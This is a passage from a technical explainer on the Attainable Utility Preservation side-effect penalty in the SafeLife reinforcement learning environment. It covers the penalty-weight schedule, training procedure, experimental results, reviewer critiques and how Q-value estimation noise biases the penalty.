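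Freezing the network also keeps the gap for a given action in a given state constant throughout the 3.9 million steps, so the penalty for that action changes only when λ does. But the network can't correct its estimates when the new agent reaches boards that the auxiliary agent rarely or never saw.

Consider one time step, with made-up values. The agent is 1.93 million steps into this phase, when λ has risen to 0.05. It is standing between an empty blue square and a fragile green pattern. It samples an action from its policy and builds a gray cell on the blue square, for which SafeLife returns a task reward of 3. The program passes the state from before the action through the frozen Q-network and reads two outputs, 14.6 for building and 14.2 for the no-op. The gap is 0.4, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and PPO records a reward of 2.98. Had the agent chosen differently, it would have received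 one of the other rewards in this table:

| Action | Task reward | Q output | Gap from no-op | Penalty | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 14.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build on the blue square | 3 | 14.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| Move away | 0 | 13.9 | 0.3 | 0.015 | −0.015 |
| Destroy a green cell | 0 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

No one would destroy a green cell for its own sake, but it might be in the way. Suppose the next empty blue square lies behind the green pattern. The agent can break through, which takes one action to destroy a cell, four moves and one action to build. Or it can go around, which takes eight moves and one action to build. If each type of action has the same gap as in the table, the two routes have these discounted totals:

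| λ | Through the pattern | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.57 | 2.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 2.10 |

The detour becomes the better route when λ reaches about 0.045. For an agent that normally takes the detour, the advantage of destroying the cell falls from +0.22 at λ = 0.001 to −0.27 at λ = 0.1, so PPO makes destroying the cell more likely at the lower λ and less likely at the higher one.

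### Raising the penalty weight gradually

Turner and colleagues increased λ linearly from 0.001 to 0.1 over the 3.9 million steps. It reached 0.01 after about 350,000 steps and 0.05 about halfway through. λ changed by only about 0.000025 per 1,000 steps, so the reward function was practically constant within an episode.

They started low because a new agent can't yet collect enough reward to offset the penalty for its movements. Suppose it acts at random and fills a blue square once every 100 steps, for an average task reward of 0.03 per step. Eight of its nine actions have a gap, and suppose that gap averages 0.5. At λ = 0.1, the average penalty is 0.044 per step, so the agent loses 0.014 per step and would do better by standing still. PPO therefore makes the no-op more likely. An agent that always chooses the no-op never fills another blue square, so it gets zero reward at every step and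 no evidence that other actions could do better. Only the entropy bonus then pushes it to try them.

At λ = 0.001, the same random agent's penalty is only 0.0004 per step, so filling squares by accident is clearly worthwhile and PPO reinforces it. By the time λ is large, the agent might fill a square every ten steps, for an average reward of 0.3 per step, which outweighs the penalties. It then needs to find a less destructive way of doing what it has already learned to do. Turner and colleagues explain the schedule similarly, saying that if side effects are penalised too heavily too soon, the agent has no time to adapt its policy and chooses inaction to avoid the penalty.

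Wainwright and Eckersley had also raised their simpler penalty gradually during training, but when its final value was too large, their agents still drifted towards inaction and never completed their goals.

For the gridworlds, Turner suggested that the designer start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful, which lowers the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This is compatible with the SafeLife schedule, which raises λ during a training run, because the designer would reduce λ between runs.

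Turner and colleagues give the starting penalty weight as 0.001 almost everywhere, including in the appendix, but as 0.01 in one sentence of the main text. With a final weight of 0.1, the two schedules differ by less than 10% at the halfway point, but starting at 0.01 would make the penalty ten times as large at the start, when the agent is most likely to give up. The single value listed for projection-based AUP suggests that its weight stayed constant.

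### The procedure in order

The whole procedure for encoder-based AUP, with its default settings, is as follows:

```
COLLECT SCREENS AND TRAIN THE ENCODER
for 100,000 steps, split evenly among the levels:
    take a uniformly random action
    store the screen
train the autoencoder on the stored screens
keep the encoder E and discard the decoder

TRAIN THE AUXILIARY Q-FUNCTION
create an auxiliary policy and a Q-network Q
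for 1,000,000 steps:
    in state s, sample action a from the auxiliary policy
    take action a and observe the next state s'
    auxiliary reward = E(s)
    update the auxiliary policy and Q with PPO
freeze Q

TRAIN THE PENALIZED AGENT
create a new policy and a value network V
for t = 1 to 3,900,000:
    lambda = 0.001 + 0.099 * t / 3,900,000
    in state s, sample action a from the new policy
    take action a and observe s' and the task reward R
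    reward = R - lambda * |Q(s, a) - Q(s, no-op)|
    update the new policy and V with PPO
```

The update lines are simplified, since PPO adjusts its networks after a batch of steps and not after each one.

The algorithm in Turner and colleagues' appendix does not match their description. Its outer loop repeats both training phases once for every step in the two phases combined. Taken literally, this would run 4.9 million training steps 4.9 million times, or 24 trillion steps. It would also resume training the auxiliary agent on every repetition, so the Q-network would not stay frozen.

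The printed algorithm also adds the AUP reward to the task reward, although the AUP reward already includes the task reward. This counts the task reward twice, which has the same effect on the agent's preferences as halving λ. The algorithm takes λ as a fixed input and omits the gradual increase. The main text and the rest of the appendix contradict the pseudocode on all of these points, so the mistakes are probably confined to the pseudocode, but anyone working from it alone would train the agent differently.

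*Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a later reimplementation by the programmer udeepam, adapts the method to Procgen, OpenAI's collection of randomly generated video games. One command trains an auxiliary Q-function and saves it to a file. A separate command loads the Q-function and trains a PPO agent with the AUP penalty, so the same Q-function can be reused for several penalized agents.

### The schedule for append-spawn

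Turner and colleagues did not explain why the agents for append-spawn practised on append-still-easy first, but the easier levels have the same building task without the spawners, whose random yellow cells make it harder to learn which actions earn reward. An agent without a penalty spent two million steps on append-still-easy and three million on append-spawn. Encoder-based AUP had to fit its extra phases into the same total:

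| Training | Random steps | Auxiliary Q-function | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on append-spawn | none | none | 2 million on append-still-easy, then 3 million on append-spawn |
| Encoder-based AUP on append-spawn | 100,000 on both | 1 million on both | 2 million on append-still-easy, then 1.9 million on append-spawn |
| Encoder-based AUP on append-still-easy | 100,000 | 1 million | 3.9 million |
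| Projection-based AUP on append-still-easy | none | 1 million | 4 million |

The auxiliary agent had to train on both kinds of level because the Q-network was frozen afterwards. If the network had been trained only on append-still-easy, it would have had to estimate values for boards full of yellow cells with no such boards in its training data.

The penalized agent had 1.9 million steps to learn the task among spawners, about a third fewer than the agent without a penalty. It also faced a substantial penalty as soon as it met spawners. If λ rose evenly over all 3.9 million steps, λ was already about 0.05 when the levels changed. By then the agent knew how to build gray cells, so it was less likely than an untrained agent to retreat into inaction. For append-still, all the agents trained for an extra million steps, six million in total.

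### What counts as doing nothing

The formula requires a no-op, which SafeLife has. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper pointed out that the choice of no-op is often unclear in more realistic settings, and the published version acknowledges that some environments don't have one.

Doing nothing may be unsafe, even when there is an obvious way to do it. Wainwright and Eckersley gave the example of a car whose penalty compares each action with letting go of the wheel. On a bend, letting go causes a crash, which would destroy the agent's ability to achieve almost any auxiliary goal. Steering preserves that ability, so it receives a large penalty, while letting go receives none. If λ is large enough, the agent maximises its penalised reward by letting go and crashing.

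Designers could give a car a different default, such as keeping to its lane at a steady speed. But they would then have to know which behaviour is harmless in every situation the car might encounter.

SafeLife's no-op is not completely neutral. The agent freezes the cells around it even when it stands still, so it could wait beside an oscillating green pattern and keep it frozen indefinitely without penalty.

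### Damage during training

The procedure also assumes that it is acceptable for the agent to do damage during training. In the thesis, Turner distinguishes AUP from safe reinforcement learning, a field that tries to prevent irrecoverable mistakes during training, but expects the two to be compatible. A reviewer of the SafeLife paper accepted that AUP did not aim to prevent such mistakes, but criticized Turner and colleagues for not discussing how serious this limitation was.

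The λ schedule makes the limitation worse because the penalty is weakest early in training, when the agent is least skilled. There is no penalty for the first 1.1 million steps, and λ stays below half its final value for another 1.93 million, so the agent spends about 60% of its training with less than half the final penalty weight. In the example above, the penalty for destroying a green cell rises from 0.006 at the start of penalized training to 0.6 at the end.

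Damage done early in training, before the full penalty applies, is harmless in SafeLife because the program can restore every broken pattern by reloading the level. A robot in a real building would need the penalty from the start, but a full penalty that early could teach it to stand still. If the robot can't be trained in simulation, a designer could add a separate method that blocks dangerous actions during learning, but Turner and colleagues did not test this combination.

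## What the learned penalty achieved in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues compared five kinds of agent on four SafeLife tasks. On every task, encoder-based AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO without a penalty, with reductions ranging from about a quarter to almost three quarters. But in append-still, the AUP agent also earned less task reward.

### The five conditions

The comparison included encoder-based AUP, projection-based AUP and two agents without a side effect penalty. One of these two learned with PPO. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function of the task reward and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper had asked for an algorithm other than PPO. However, both kinds of AUP agent still learned with PPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty works with other algorithms.

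The remaining condition, Naive, uses Wainwright and Eckersley's simple 2019 penalty. It subtracts from the reward the L1 distance between the current and starting boards, which is roughly the number of changed cells.

For each task, the program generated four curricula of eight levels. Turner and colleagues trained each kind of agent with five random seeds on three of the curricula and with three seeds on the fourth. The seed sets the agent's starting weights and the randomness in its exploration. This makes 18 runs per condition and task, or 15 for DQN, which they did not train on the fourth curriculum. They tuned the settings on append-still-easy, then used the same settings on the other three tasks. They measured each agent on the levels it had trained on.

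### Results by task

The table compares the agents at the end of training, after six million steps for append-still and five million for the other tasks. Turner gives the same percentages in his thesis.

| Task | Encoder-based AUP: side effects as a share of PPO's | Encoder-based AUP: task reward | Projection-based AUP | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher than PPO | Same reward as the L1 penalty, same side effects as DQN | Few side effects, less reward than encoder-based AUP |
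| Prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO | Frequent side effects | Far fewer side effects than encoder-based AUP |
| Append-still | 63% | Lower than PPO and DQN | Slightly worse than encoder-based AUP on both measures | Fewer side effects and less reward than encoder-based AUP |
| Append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | 52% of PPO's side effects | Usually no reward |

Encoder-based AUP reduced side effects most on the task used for tuning. On the other three tasks, it caused an average of 59% as many side effects as PPO.

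Append-spawn provides the best evidence that the penalty works. An agent that stands still gets a side effect score close to zero, so a low score can mean the agent did very little. In append-spawn, the AUP agent completed more of the task than PPO and caused less damage, even though it had about a third fewer training steps with spawners present.

The append-still result is weaker because the AUP agent may have avoided some damage by doing less. Its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO and a limit of about 1,000. If the agent took 100 steps when it finished a level and otherwise got stuck until the limit, an average of 780 would mean it got stuck three times out of four. Turner and his co-authors also published recordings of randomly selected episodes, and in one of the two pairs for append-still, both agents earned some reward and then stalled.

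In a post about the paper, Turner and colleagues listed as an open question why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks easier. The tuning might explain part of the difference. They tuned on append-still-easy, which is a building task like append-spawn, and the append-spawn agents practised on it first. Prune-still-easy is the only one of the four tasks that rewards the agent for destroying living cells. The loss of colour in the encoder's pictures may also matter more there, because the agent has to remove red cells while sparing green ones. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The damage in prune-still-easy was avoidable, since agents with the L1 penalty avoided much more of it.

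### Why the L1 penalty works only on still boards

Without spawners, the board stays the same until the agent disturbs it, so the agent causes every change. Wainwright and Eckersley exempted the goal cells and the agent's own cell from their version of the L1 penalty. Most of the remaining changes are to green cells, which are the cells the side effect score counts. The L1 penalty therefore comes close to penalizing that score directly, and it needs no encoder or auxiliary Q-function.

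This penalty is also severe. The agent loses 1 point when a cell changes and regains it if it restores the cell. Destroying a 2 × 2 green block loses 4 points, while building a gray cell on a blue square earns 3. The agent would have to fill two extra squares to offset one broken block, which helps explain why it often earned less than the AUP agent.

Wainwright and Eckersley's own results show how much spawners change the outcome. They tested agents with and without the penalty on 100 levels per task. Reward and damage are fractions of the maximum:

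| Task | Penalty per changed cell | Reward | Episode length | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| Append-still | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 |
| Prune-still | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| Prune-still | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| Append-spawn | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 |
| Append-spawn | 1 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 |

In append-still, the penalty reduced damage by 40% and the agent's reward by about an eighth. In append-spawn, it reduced damage by only 15% and reward by 40%. With a penalty of 1.5 per cell, the append-spawn agent earned 3% of the available reward.

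Spawners cause this failure because the agent is penalized for changes it did not make. Soon after a level starts, new yellow cells bring a large negative reward whatever the agent does. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents trained on one level after another, so this loss penalized them for finishing a level and starting the next. The yellow cells also keep appearing and dying. If ten of them change at random in one step, each adding or subtracting 1, the reward typically swings by about 3, as much as the agent earns for a gray cell. This makes it hard for the agent to learn which of its actions increased the reward. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

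AUP avoids most of this noise because the values of acting and waiting both include the spawners' expected effects, which largely cancel out.

The L1 penalty also treats all changes alike. It penalizes pushing a crate into the open as much as wedging it permanently in a corner, although the agent can undo only the first. Turner and colleagues observed that AUP penalized agents little for moving crates, while the L1 penalty constrained them more. SafeLife's side effect score doesn't reflect this advantage, because it counts only green cells.

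### Did the penalty speed up learning?

Encoder-based AUP earned more reward than PPO in append-still-easy and append-spawn. No policy can earn more task reward than the optimal one, so PPO's policies must have been suboptimal. Wainwright and Eckersley had found that their penalty almost always reduced performance, and speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce it somewhat. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal policies but not of learned ones.

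They suggested that the penalty acts as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards good behaviour before it has learned the task. Designers normally need to understand the task to write a shaping reward, such as one that rewards a robot for each step towards a door. It would therefore be surprising if an arbitrary encoder produced one.

In the version of the paper submitted for review, the AUP agent learned the append-still-easy task faster than PPO. It began the task 1.1 million steps after PPO, but was competitive by step 1.75 million and consistently ahead by step 2.75 million. The paper also noted that AUP agents finished most tasks in fewer steps, and suggested that the small penalty for each movement might encourage shorter routes.

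But the L1 penalty also made the agent learn faster than PPO on append-still-easy in that version, so the benefit may come from discouraging disturbance in general. A broken green pattern can spread into the blue squares and ruin what the agent has built, so an agent that leaves the patterns alone might learn the task more easily. The penalty was also very weak when AUP caught up, with λ still below 0.02. The published append-still results show the opposite, with lower reward and longer episodes than PPO.

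One way to test the hypothesis would be to penalize an agent by a small fixed amount for every action except the no-op. Another would be to scramble the auxiliary Q-function's outputs, which would keep the size of the penalties but remove their meaning. If either agent learned as quickly as the AUP agent, preserving auxiliary values would not explain the faster learning. Turner and colleagues reported neither control and left open how much shaping the penalty provides.

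### How much the results depend on the levels

The submitted version had only three trials per condition, each with its own set of eight levels. The published version had 18 runs on four sets, and several results changed considerably:

| Result | Submitted version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy: AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Less than 5% | 27.8% |
| Append-still: episode length | AUP's about half of PPO's 548 | AUP's about 780, PPO's 472 |
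| Append-spawn: AUP's reward as a share of PPO's | 131% | 111% |
| Append-spawn: AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | 46% | 39% |
| Append-spawn: projection-based AUP | Failed to learn | Removed 48% of PPO's side effects |

In both versions, encoder-based AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO on all four tasks. The claims about speed changed much more between versions. AUP's advantage in episode length on append-still reversed, and projection-based AUP went from failing completely on append-spawn to performing fairly close to encoder-based AUP. Different settings may explain some of these changes. The submitted version gives the final penalty weight as 0.01 in its main text but 0.1 in its appendix.

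Turner and colleagues acknowledged in the post that results varied a lot between sets of levels. They asked how often AUP does relatively worse because of the levels it happens to get. The episode lengths they plotted for each set also differed widely. The published paper describes performance as sensitive to the curriculum.

Because of this variation, the 18 runs are less informative than 18 runs on different curricula would be. Running another seed on the same curriculum helps measure how much chance affects training, but it adds no new levels. With only four curricula, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.6 times the standard deviation across curricula in each direction.

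A reviewer complained that several of the main results overlapped heavily, making it unclear how important AUP's advantage was. The shaded bands in the submitted version covered one standard deviation on either side of the average. These can overlap even when one method reliably beats another. Suppose PPO has side-effect scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40 on four curricula, and AUP has scores of 6, 12, 18 and 24. The bands overlap, yet AUP has 40% fewer side effects on every curriculum. All the conditions used the same levels, so comparing them within each curriculum is fairer than comparing the bands.

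### Testing on familiar levels

Another reviewer asked whether the agents were evaluated on new levels, and marked the question as crucial. Turner and his co-authors replied that they had evaluated each agent on its own training levels. In 3.9 million steps, with episodes of at most about 1,000 steps, an AUP agent plays each of its eight levels at least about 500 times. It could learn a safe route through each level without learning to avoid side effects on an unfamiliar board.

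The penalized agent and PPO both had familiar levels, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But the experiment does not test whether the penalty generalizes to new levels, and generalization was one reason for replacing the table with a neural network. A separate parameter sweep included agents that got a new level in every episode.

Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, a public benchmark based on the game, uses a stricter procedure. Agents see each training level only once, then play 100 fixed test levels ten times each. The results in the L1 table above also come from 100 fixed levels not used for training.

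The reviewer who asked about new levels recommended acceptance but considered the paper a proof of concept that AUP can scale, not a thorough evaluation of AUP against its competitors. Another reviewer wanted comparisons with established safe reinforcement learning methods, including constrained policy optimization, which limits the expected total of a cost that the designer specifies.

### What a percentage of side effects means

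The reviewer who raised the overlapping results also asked what it means for AUP to have 46% of PPO's side effects, and how that would translate to a more realistic environment. Turner and his co-authors replied that an agent with half the side effect score disturbs roughly half as many green cells. They also pointed to recordings of the agents playing append-spawn.

The ratio of an AUP agent's side effects to a PPO agent's doesn't measure how much damage remains. Wainwright and Eckersley's unpenalized agents did 27% of the maximum damage to green patterns in append-spawn. If the 2020 PPO agents did as much, an AUP agent with 39% of their side effects would do about 11% of the maximum. The same calculation for append-still gives 22%. These estimates are rough because the levels and training differed between the two studies.

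Partnership on AI's benchmark offers another way to judge the difference. Its score combines reward, speed and side effects:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

A perfect agent scores close to 100, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and practised humans reach the low to mid 90s. Cutting side effects from 27% to 11% would add about 32 points, but the remaining 11% would still subtract 22.

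Applying these results to a realistic environment is harder. Every green cell counts the same in SafeLife, so breaking half as many is about half as bad. In a factory, an agent could cause 39% as many accidents and still do more harm if the remaining ones were the serious ones. Turner and his co-authors did not offer a way to convert SafeLife's side-effect scores into real-world harm. They argued that realistic settings may have too many possible side effects for people to label, which favours a penalty that needs no labels.

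The side effect score can also depend on how the researchers average it. A reviewer noticed that, in the submitted version, the default AUP agent scored about zero in the parameter sweep but visibly higher on its learning curve. Turner and his co-authors explained that the sweep used only the last episode of each run, while the curve showed a rolling average.

### Replications and later SafeLife results

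Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the AUP results in SafeLife. Partnership on AI's benchmark page mentions that researchers have applied AUP to the game but gives no score for it. The documentation for udeepam's Procgen adaptation reports no results.

In the closest later experiment in SafeLife, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*) trained a separate "safe agent" on SafeLife's side effect signal, then penalized the main agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the safe agent's. They described this method as complementary to AUP. They tested building and removal tasks on 100 levels that the agents had not trained on. They compared SARL with Wainwright and Eckersley's simple penalty, so the results do not show how AUP would have done on those levels.

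*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) tested AUP in small gridworlds again, with 20 random auxiliary rewards and episodes of 20 steps. One version dropped the absolute value, so it penalized actions that raised the average auxiliary value and rewarded actions that lowered it. This version learned the same behaviour as ordinary AUP in those levels. The experiment used the tabular settings from 2019, so it provides no further evidence about penalties that a neural network has to learn.

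## How errors in the Q-function distort the penalty

The AUP formula uses optimal auxiliary values, which nobody can compute exactly in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues describe the learned Q-network as a stand-in for these values but did not report how closely it matched them. The estimates can be wrong because the auxiliary agent plays imperfectly, the network is noisy, the penalized agent reaches unfamiliar boards, or an effect is too far away to register. The penalized agent may also learn to exploit the errors.

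Errors matter more in AUP than in most uses of a Q-function. An agent that uses Q-values to choose its actions only has to rank them correctly. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) bounds the loss from choosing the action with the highest estimate at twice the largest estimation error, and the bound is tighter when near-ties are rare. If every estimate is within 0.5 of the correct value and the best action leads by more than 1, the agent loses nothing. But AUP uses the size of the difference between two estimates, which errors of 0.5 can change by up to 1, however clear the ranking is.

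### How large the true differences are

Turner and colleagues' Proposition 1, the bound of $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ on the effect of a reversible change, gives a scale for judging these errors. For auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.97$, it grows with the number of steps $k$ as follows:

| Steps needed to undo the change | Largest possible difference in value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
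| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 31.7 |
| Impossible to undo | 33.3 |

These are the largest differences any auxiliary reward could produce, and a typical reward would produce smaller ones. The encoder's output can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If it ranged from −2 to 2, every number in the table would be four times as large.

A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' submission objected that their theory did not show that penalties for movement are small in stochastic environments. The only remaining bound there is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 20 if $\gamma$ is above 0.95. The published proposition still applies only if the agent is certain it can undo the change. In append-spawn, where yellow cells appear at random, the agent can't be certain of restoring the exact board.

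A Q-value error of 0.5 is half the largest difference that a move reversible in one step can make. Yet it would be impressive accuracy for a neural network, since it is only 1.5% of the maximum value of 33.

Researchers have seen the same mismatch of scales in other Q-functions, between the value of a state and the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports an average state value of about 15 and an average action gap of about 0.04 for an agent trained on the video game Seaquest. Small amounts of noise could therefore change which action looked best.

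Training may not make the network more precise where the gaps are small. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that minimizing squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in every state, even if the gaps in some states are far smaller than in others. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for its results and calls for further experiments.

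*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changed the learning rule to widen the gaps and argued that wider gaps make the choice of action less vulnerable to error. But this could distort AUP's penalty. If the new rule lowers the values of harmless actions that the auxiliary agent wouldn't choose, AUP would treat the lower values as side effects, even though the agent can still rank its actions correctly.

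### The value of an imperfect policy

Turner and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained the Q-network on the actions that the auxiliary agent chose. If they did, the network estimated the value of an imperfect policy instead of the optimal value. The following example, which is not from their paper, shows how this affects the penalty.

Take again a pattern that the agent can destroy but never rebuild, with an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while it stands. Let $p$ be the probability that the auxiliary agent destroys the pattern at any given step. Under this policy, the standing pattern is worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, so the gap between destroying it now and doing nothing for one step is

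$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

| Chance that the auxiliary agent destroys the pattern at each step | Gap at γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3 |
| 1% | 24.4 |
| 10% | 7.6 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0.97 |

The best policy for this reward never destroys the pattern, so the correct gap is 32.3. If the auxiliary agent accidentally destroys the pattern on one step in a hundred, the gap and the penalty both shrink by a quarter.

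If the sign of the reward is reversed, the correct gap is only 0.97. An auxiliary agent that has hardly learned anything and destroys the pattern on 1% of steps would then produce a gap 25 times too large. The table holds for both signs because reversing the sign of a reward reverses the sign of every value of a fixed policy, so the sizes of the gaps don't change.

Imperfect training can therefore weaken or strengthen the penalty. It might even have helped in SafeLife, where the sign of the encoder's output is random. If an auxiliary policy ignored its reward completely, the penalty would be the same for either sign. This penalty could also detect the off-switch problem from the gridworlds, because a policy that seldom disables the switch earns much less after a no-op than after disabling it. But it would no longer measure attainable value, and Turner and colleagues did not test it.

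The Q-network may also misestimate the returns of the policy it evaluates. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared value networks' predictions with the returns that simulated robots earned. On a walking task, the networks fitted their training targets well, even on held-out data, but their estimates were off from the true values by about 50%. The targets depended on the networks' earlier estimates, so a small training error did not mean that the values were correct.

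Another problem is that the policy keeps improving while the network learns. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) found that the true value often grows much faster than the network's predictions. They argued that PPO works well mainly because it updates its value network many times after each batch of experience. When they made PPO train on each batch as a whole instead of splitting it into small pieces, it made fewer updates, and on a hopping task its value estimates became poor and it failed to find a good policy. An older, simpler algorithm matched or beat PPO on standard robot-control benchmarks once it also made more value updates.

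If the auxiliary agent was still improving after its million steps, Turner and colleagues may have frozen the Q-network while it reflected an older, worse policy. They could have removed this lag by holding the policy fixed and training the network further, but this would not have removed the effects of the policy's own mistakes.

### How noise becomes a penalty

Suppose the target is right but the estimates are noisy. Turner and colleagues did not analyze this case, and nobody appears to have published the following calculation for AUP. It uses only standard statistics and assumed error sizes.

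Let $d$ be the true difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)$. Each of the two estimates has an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The estimated difference then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of

$$\tau = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Errors that the two estimates share cancel out. If the network overrates the whole board by 3, both outputs are 3 too high and the difference between them stays the same. The errors in the two outputs are probably highly correlated, because all nine outputs depend on the same hidden layers. But any error that affects only one of the two outputs stays in the difference.

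The penalty uses the absolute value of this difference. If the errors are normally distributed, the absolute value follows a folded normal distribution, so called because the negative half of the bell curve folds over onto the positive half. Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\hat d\,\right| = \tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-d^2/2\tau^2} + d\left[1 - 2\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\tau}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated difference and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

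If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, then $\tau = 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.2} = 0.224$. An action that changes nothing has a true gap of $d = 0$, so only the first term remains, and the average measured gap is $0.224 \times 0.798 = 0.178$. Positive and negative errors would cancel in an ordinary average, but the absolute value makes both count as side effects. For an action with a true gap of 0.3, the first term is 0.073 and the second is 0.246, so the average measured gap is 0.319.

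The result depends heavily on the correlation. The last three columns give the average measured gap for actions with different true gaps:

| Correlation of the errors | Spread of the difference (τ) | True gap of 0 | True gap of 0.3 | True gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.614 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0.469 | 6.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | 0.178 | 0.319 | 6.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.300 | 6.00 |

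Noise of this size barely affects the average penalty for a very destructive action. It mostly penalizes harmless actions and hides differences between small effects. With uncorrelated errors, the penalty for an action that changes nothing is 92% of the penalty for an action with a true gap of 0.3.

The no-op always has a penalty of zero, so noise encourages the agent to stand still. At a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, a measured gap of 0.178 reduces the reward by 0.018 per step. An agent that keeps moving would lose a discounted total of about 0.6, compared with the 3 points it earns for one gray cell. This loss is modest, but it grows in proportion to $\lambda$ and would reach 5.9 at $\lambda = 1$, nearly the reward for two gray cells.

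Noise would be a bigger problem for a robot that makes many decisions per second. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier results showing that the gaps between the values of different actions shrink in proportion to the time step. If a robot acts for a tenth of a second instead of a full second, it has less time to change anything.

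Suppose a one-second movement has a true gap of 0.3. If the robot makes ten decisions in that second, each has a true gap of about 0.03, and the total is still 0.3. But if the noise stays at $\tau = 0.224$, each short action has an average measured gap of 0.18. The ten measured gaps add up to 1.8, compared with 0.319 when the movement is a single action, so faster control would make the penalty almost entirely noise.

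### Making errors cancel

A network that placed more of its error in the part shared by all actions would have a higher $\rho$. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, tested a design that might do this, though they were trying to speed up learning. They added a final layer that takes one number per action and adds $k$ times their average to each. With $k = 2$, the numbers 3 and 1 become 7 and 5, so both rise by 4 and their difference is still 2.

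The layer also changes how the agent learns the values. Ordinary tabular Q-learning updates only the entry for the action the agent took, so all of the update's noise enters the difference between that action's value and the others. Nagarajan and colleagues usually set $k$ equal to the number of actions.

With nine actions, the update rule raises every other action's value by 11 units for every 12 units it adds to the chosen action's value, so only a twelfth of the update changes the difference between them.

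On 57 Atari video games, the layer increased the action gap relative to the average value in the large majority of games and reduced overestimation in all of them. The proposed explanation for the wider gaps was that the network could devote more of its capacity to the differences between actions. Unlike the 2015 learning rule, the layer does not change the values that the network is trained to estimate, so it would not inflate the AUP penalty by design. The experiments used DQN-style agents, and nobody appears to have tried the layer with AUP. Another possibility is to learn the difference from the no-op directly, without first estimating the two large values.

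### More auxiliary rewards or more networks

Using more auxiliary rewards does not remove the bias, because AUP takes the absolute value of each reward's gap before averaging. If every reward has a true gap of 0 and an average measured gap of 0.178, the average over any number of rewards is still 0.178.

Using more auxiliary rewards only makes the false penalty more consistent. With one reward, the measured gap for a harmless action has a standard deviation of 0.135, so some harmless actions get almost no penalty. With eight rewards whose errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.048, and nearly every harmless action gets a penalty. This may be one reason agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one in Turner and colleagues' parameter sweep.

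Training several networks for the same reward would work better, provided that the program averages their estimated differences before taking the absolute value. Positive and negative errors can then cancel. With four networks and independent errors, the spread falls from 0.224 to 0.112:

| Method | Average measured gap when the true gap is 0 | Average measured gap when the true gap is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
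| One reward, one network | 0.178 | 0.319 |
| Eight rewards, one network each | 0.178 | 0.319 |
| One reward, average of four networks | 0.089 | 0.300 |

Networks trained the same way tend to make some of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. If half the variance were common to all the networks, averaging four of them would reduce the false gap only to 0.141, and no number of networks would bring it below 0.126.

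*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) shows how hard it is to make two estimates independent. It compares agents whose two Q-functions share most of a network, part of one, or nothing. Sharing less of the network reduced the overlap between the two Q-functions' errors, as measured by overestimation. Training each Q-function on its own data reduced overestimation further, but substantially harmed the agents with fully separate networks. Saving several versions of one network from a single training run would take less compute than training separate networks, but a delayed copy stays heavily correlated with the original.

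### When noise raises the values themselves

Noise can also cause overestimation if the training target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, as in Q-learning. The action with the highest estimate is often one whose error happens to be positive. If nine actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate will be 0.74 too high on average.

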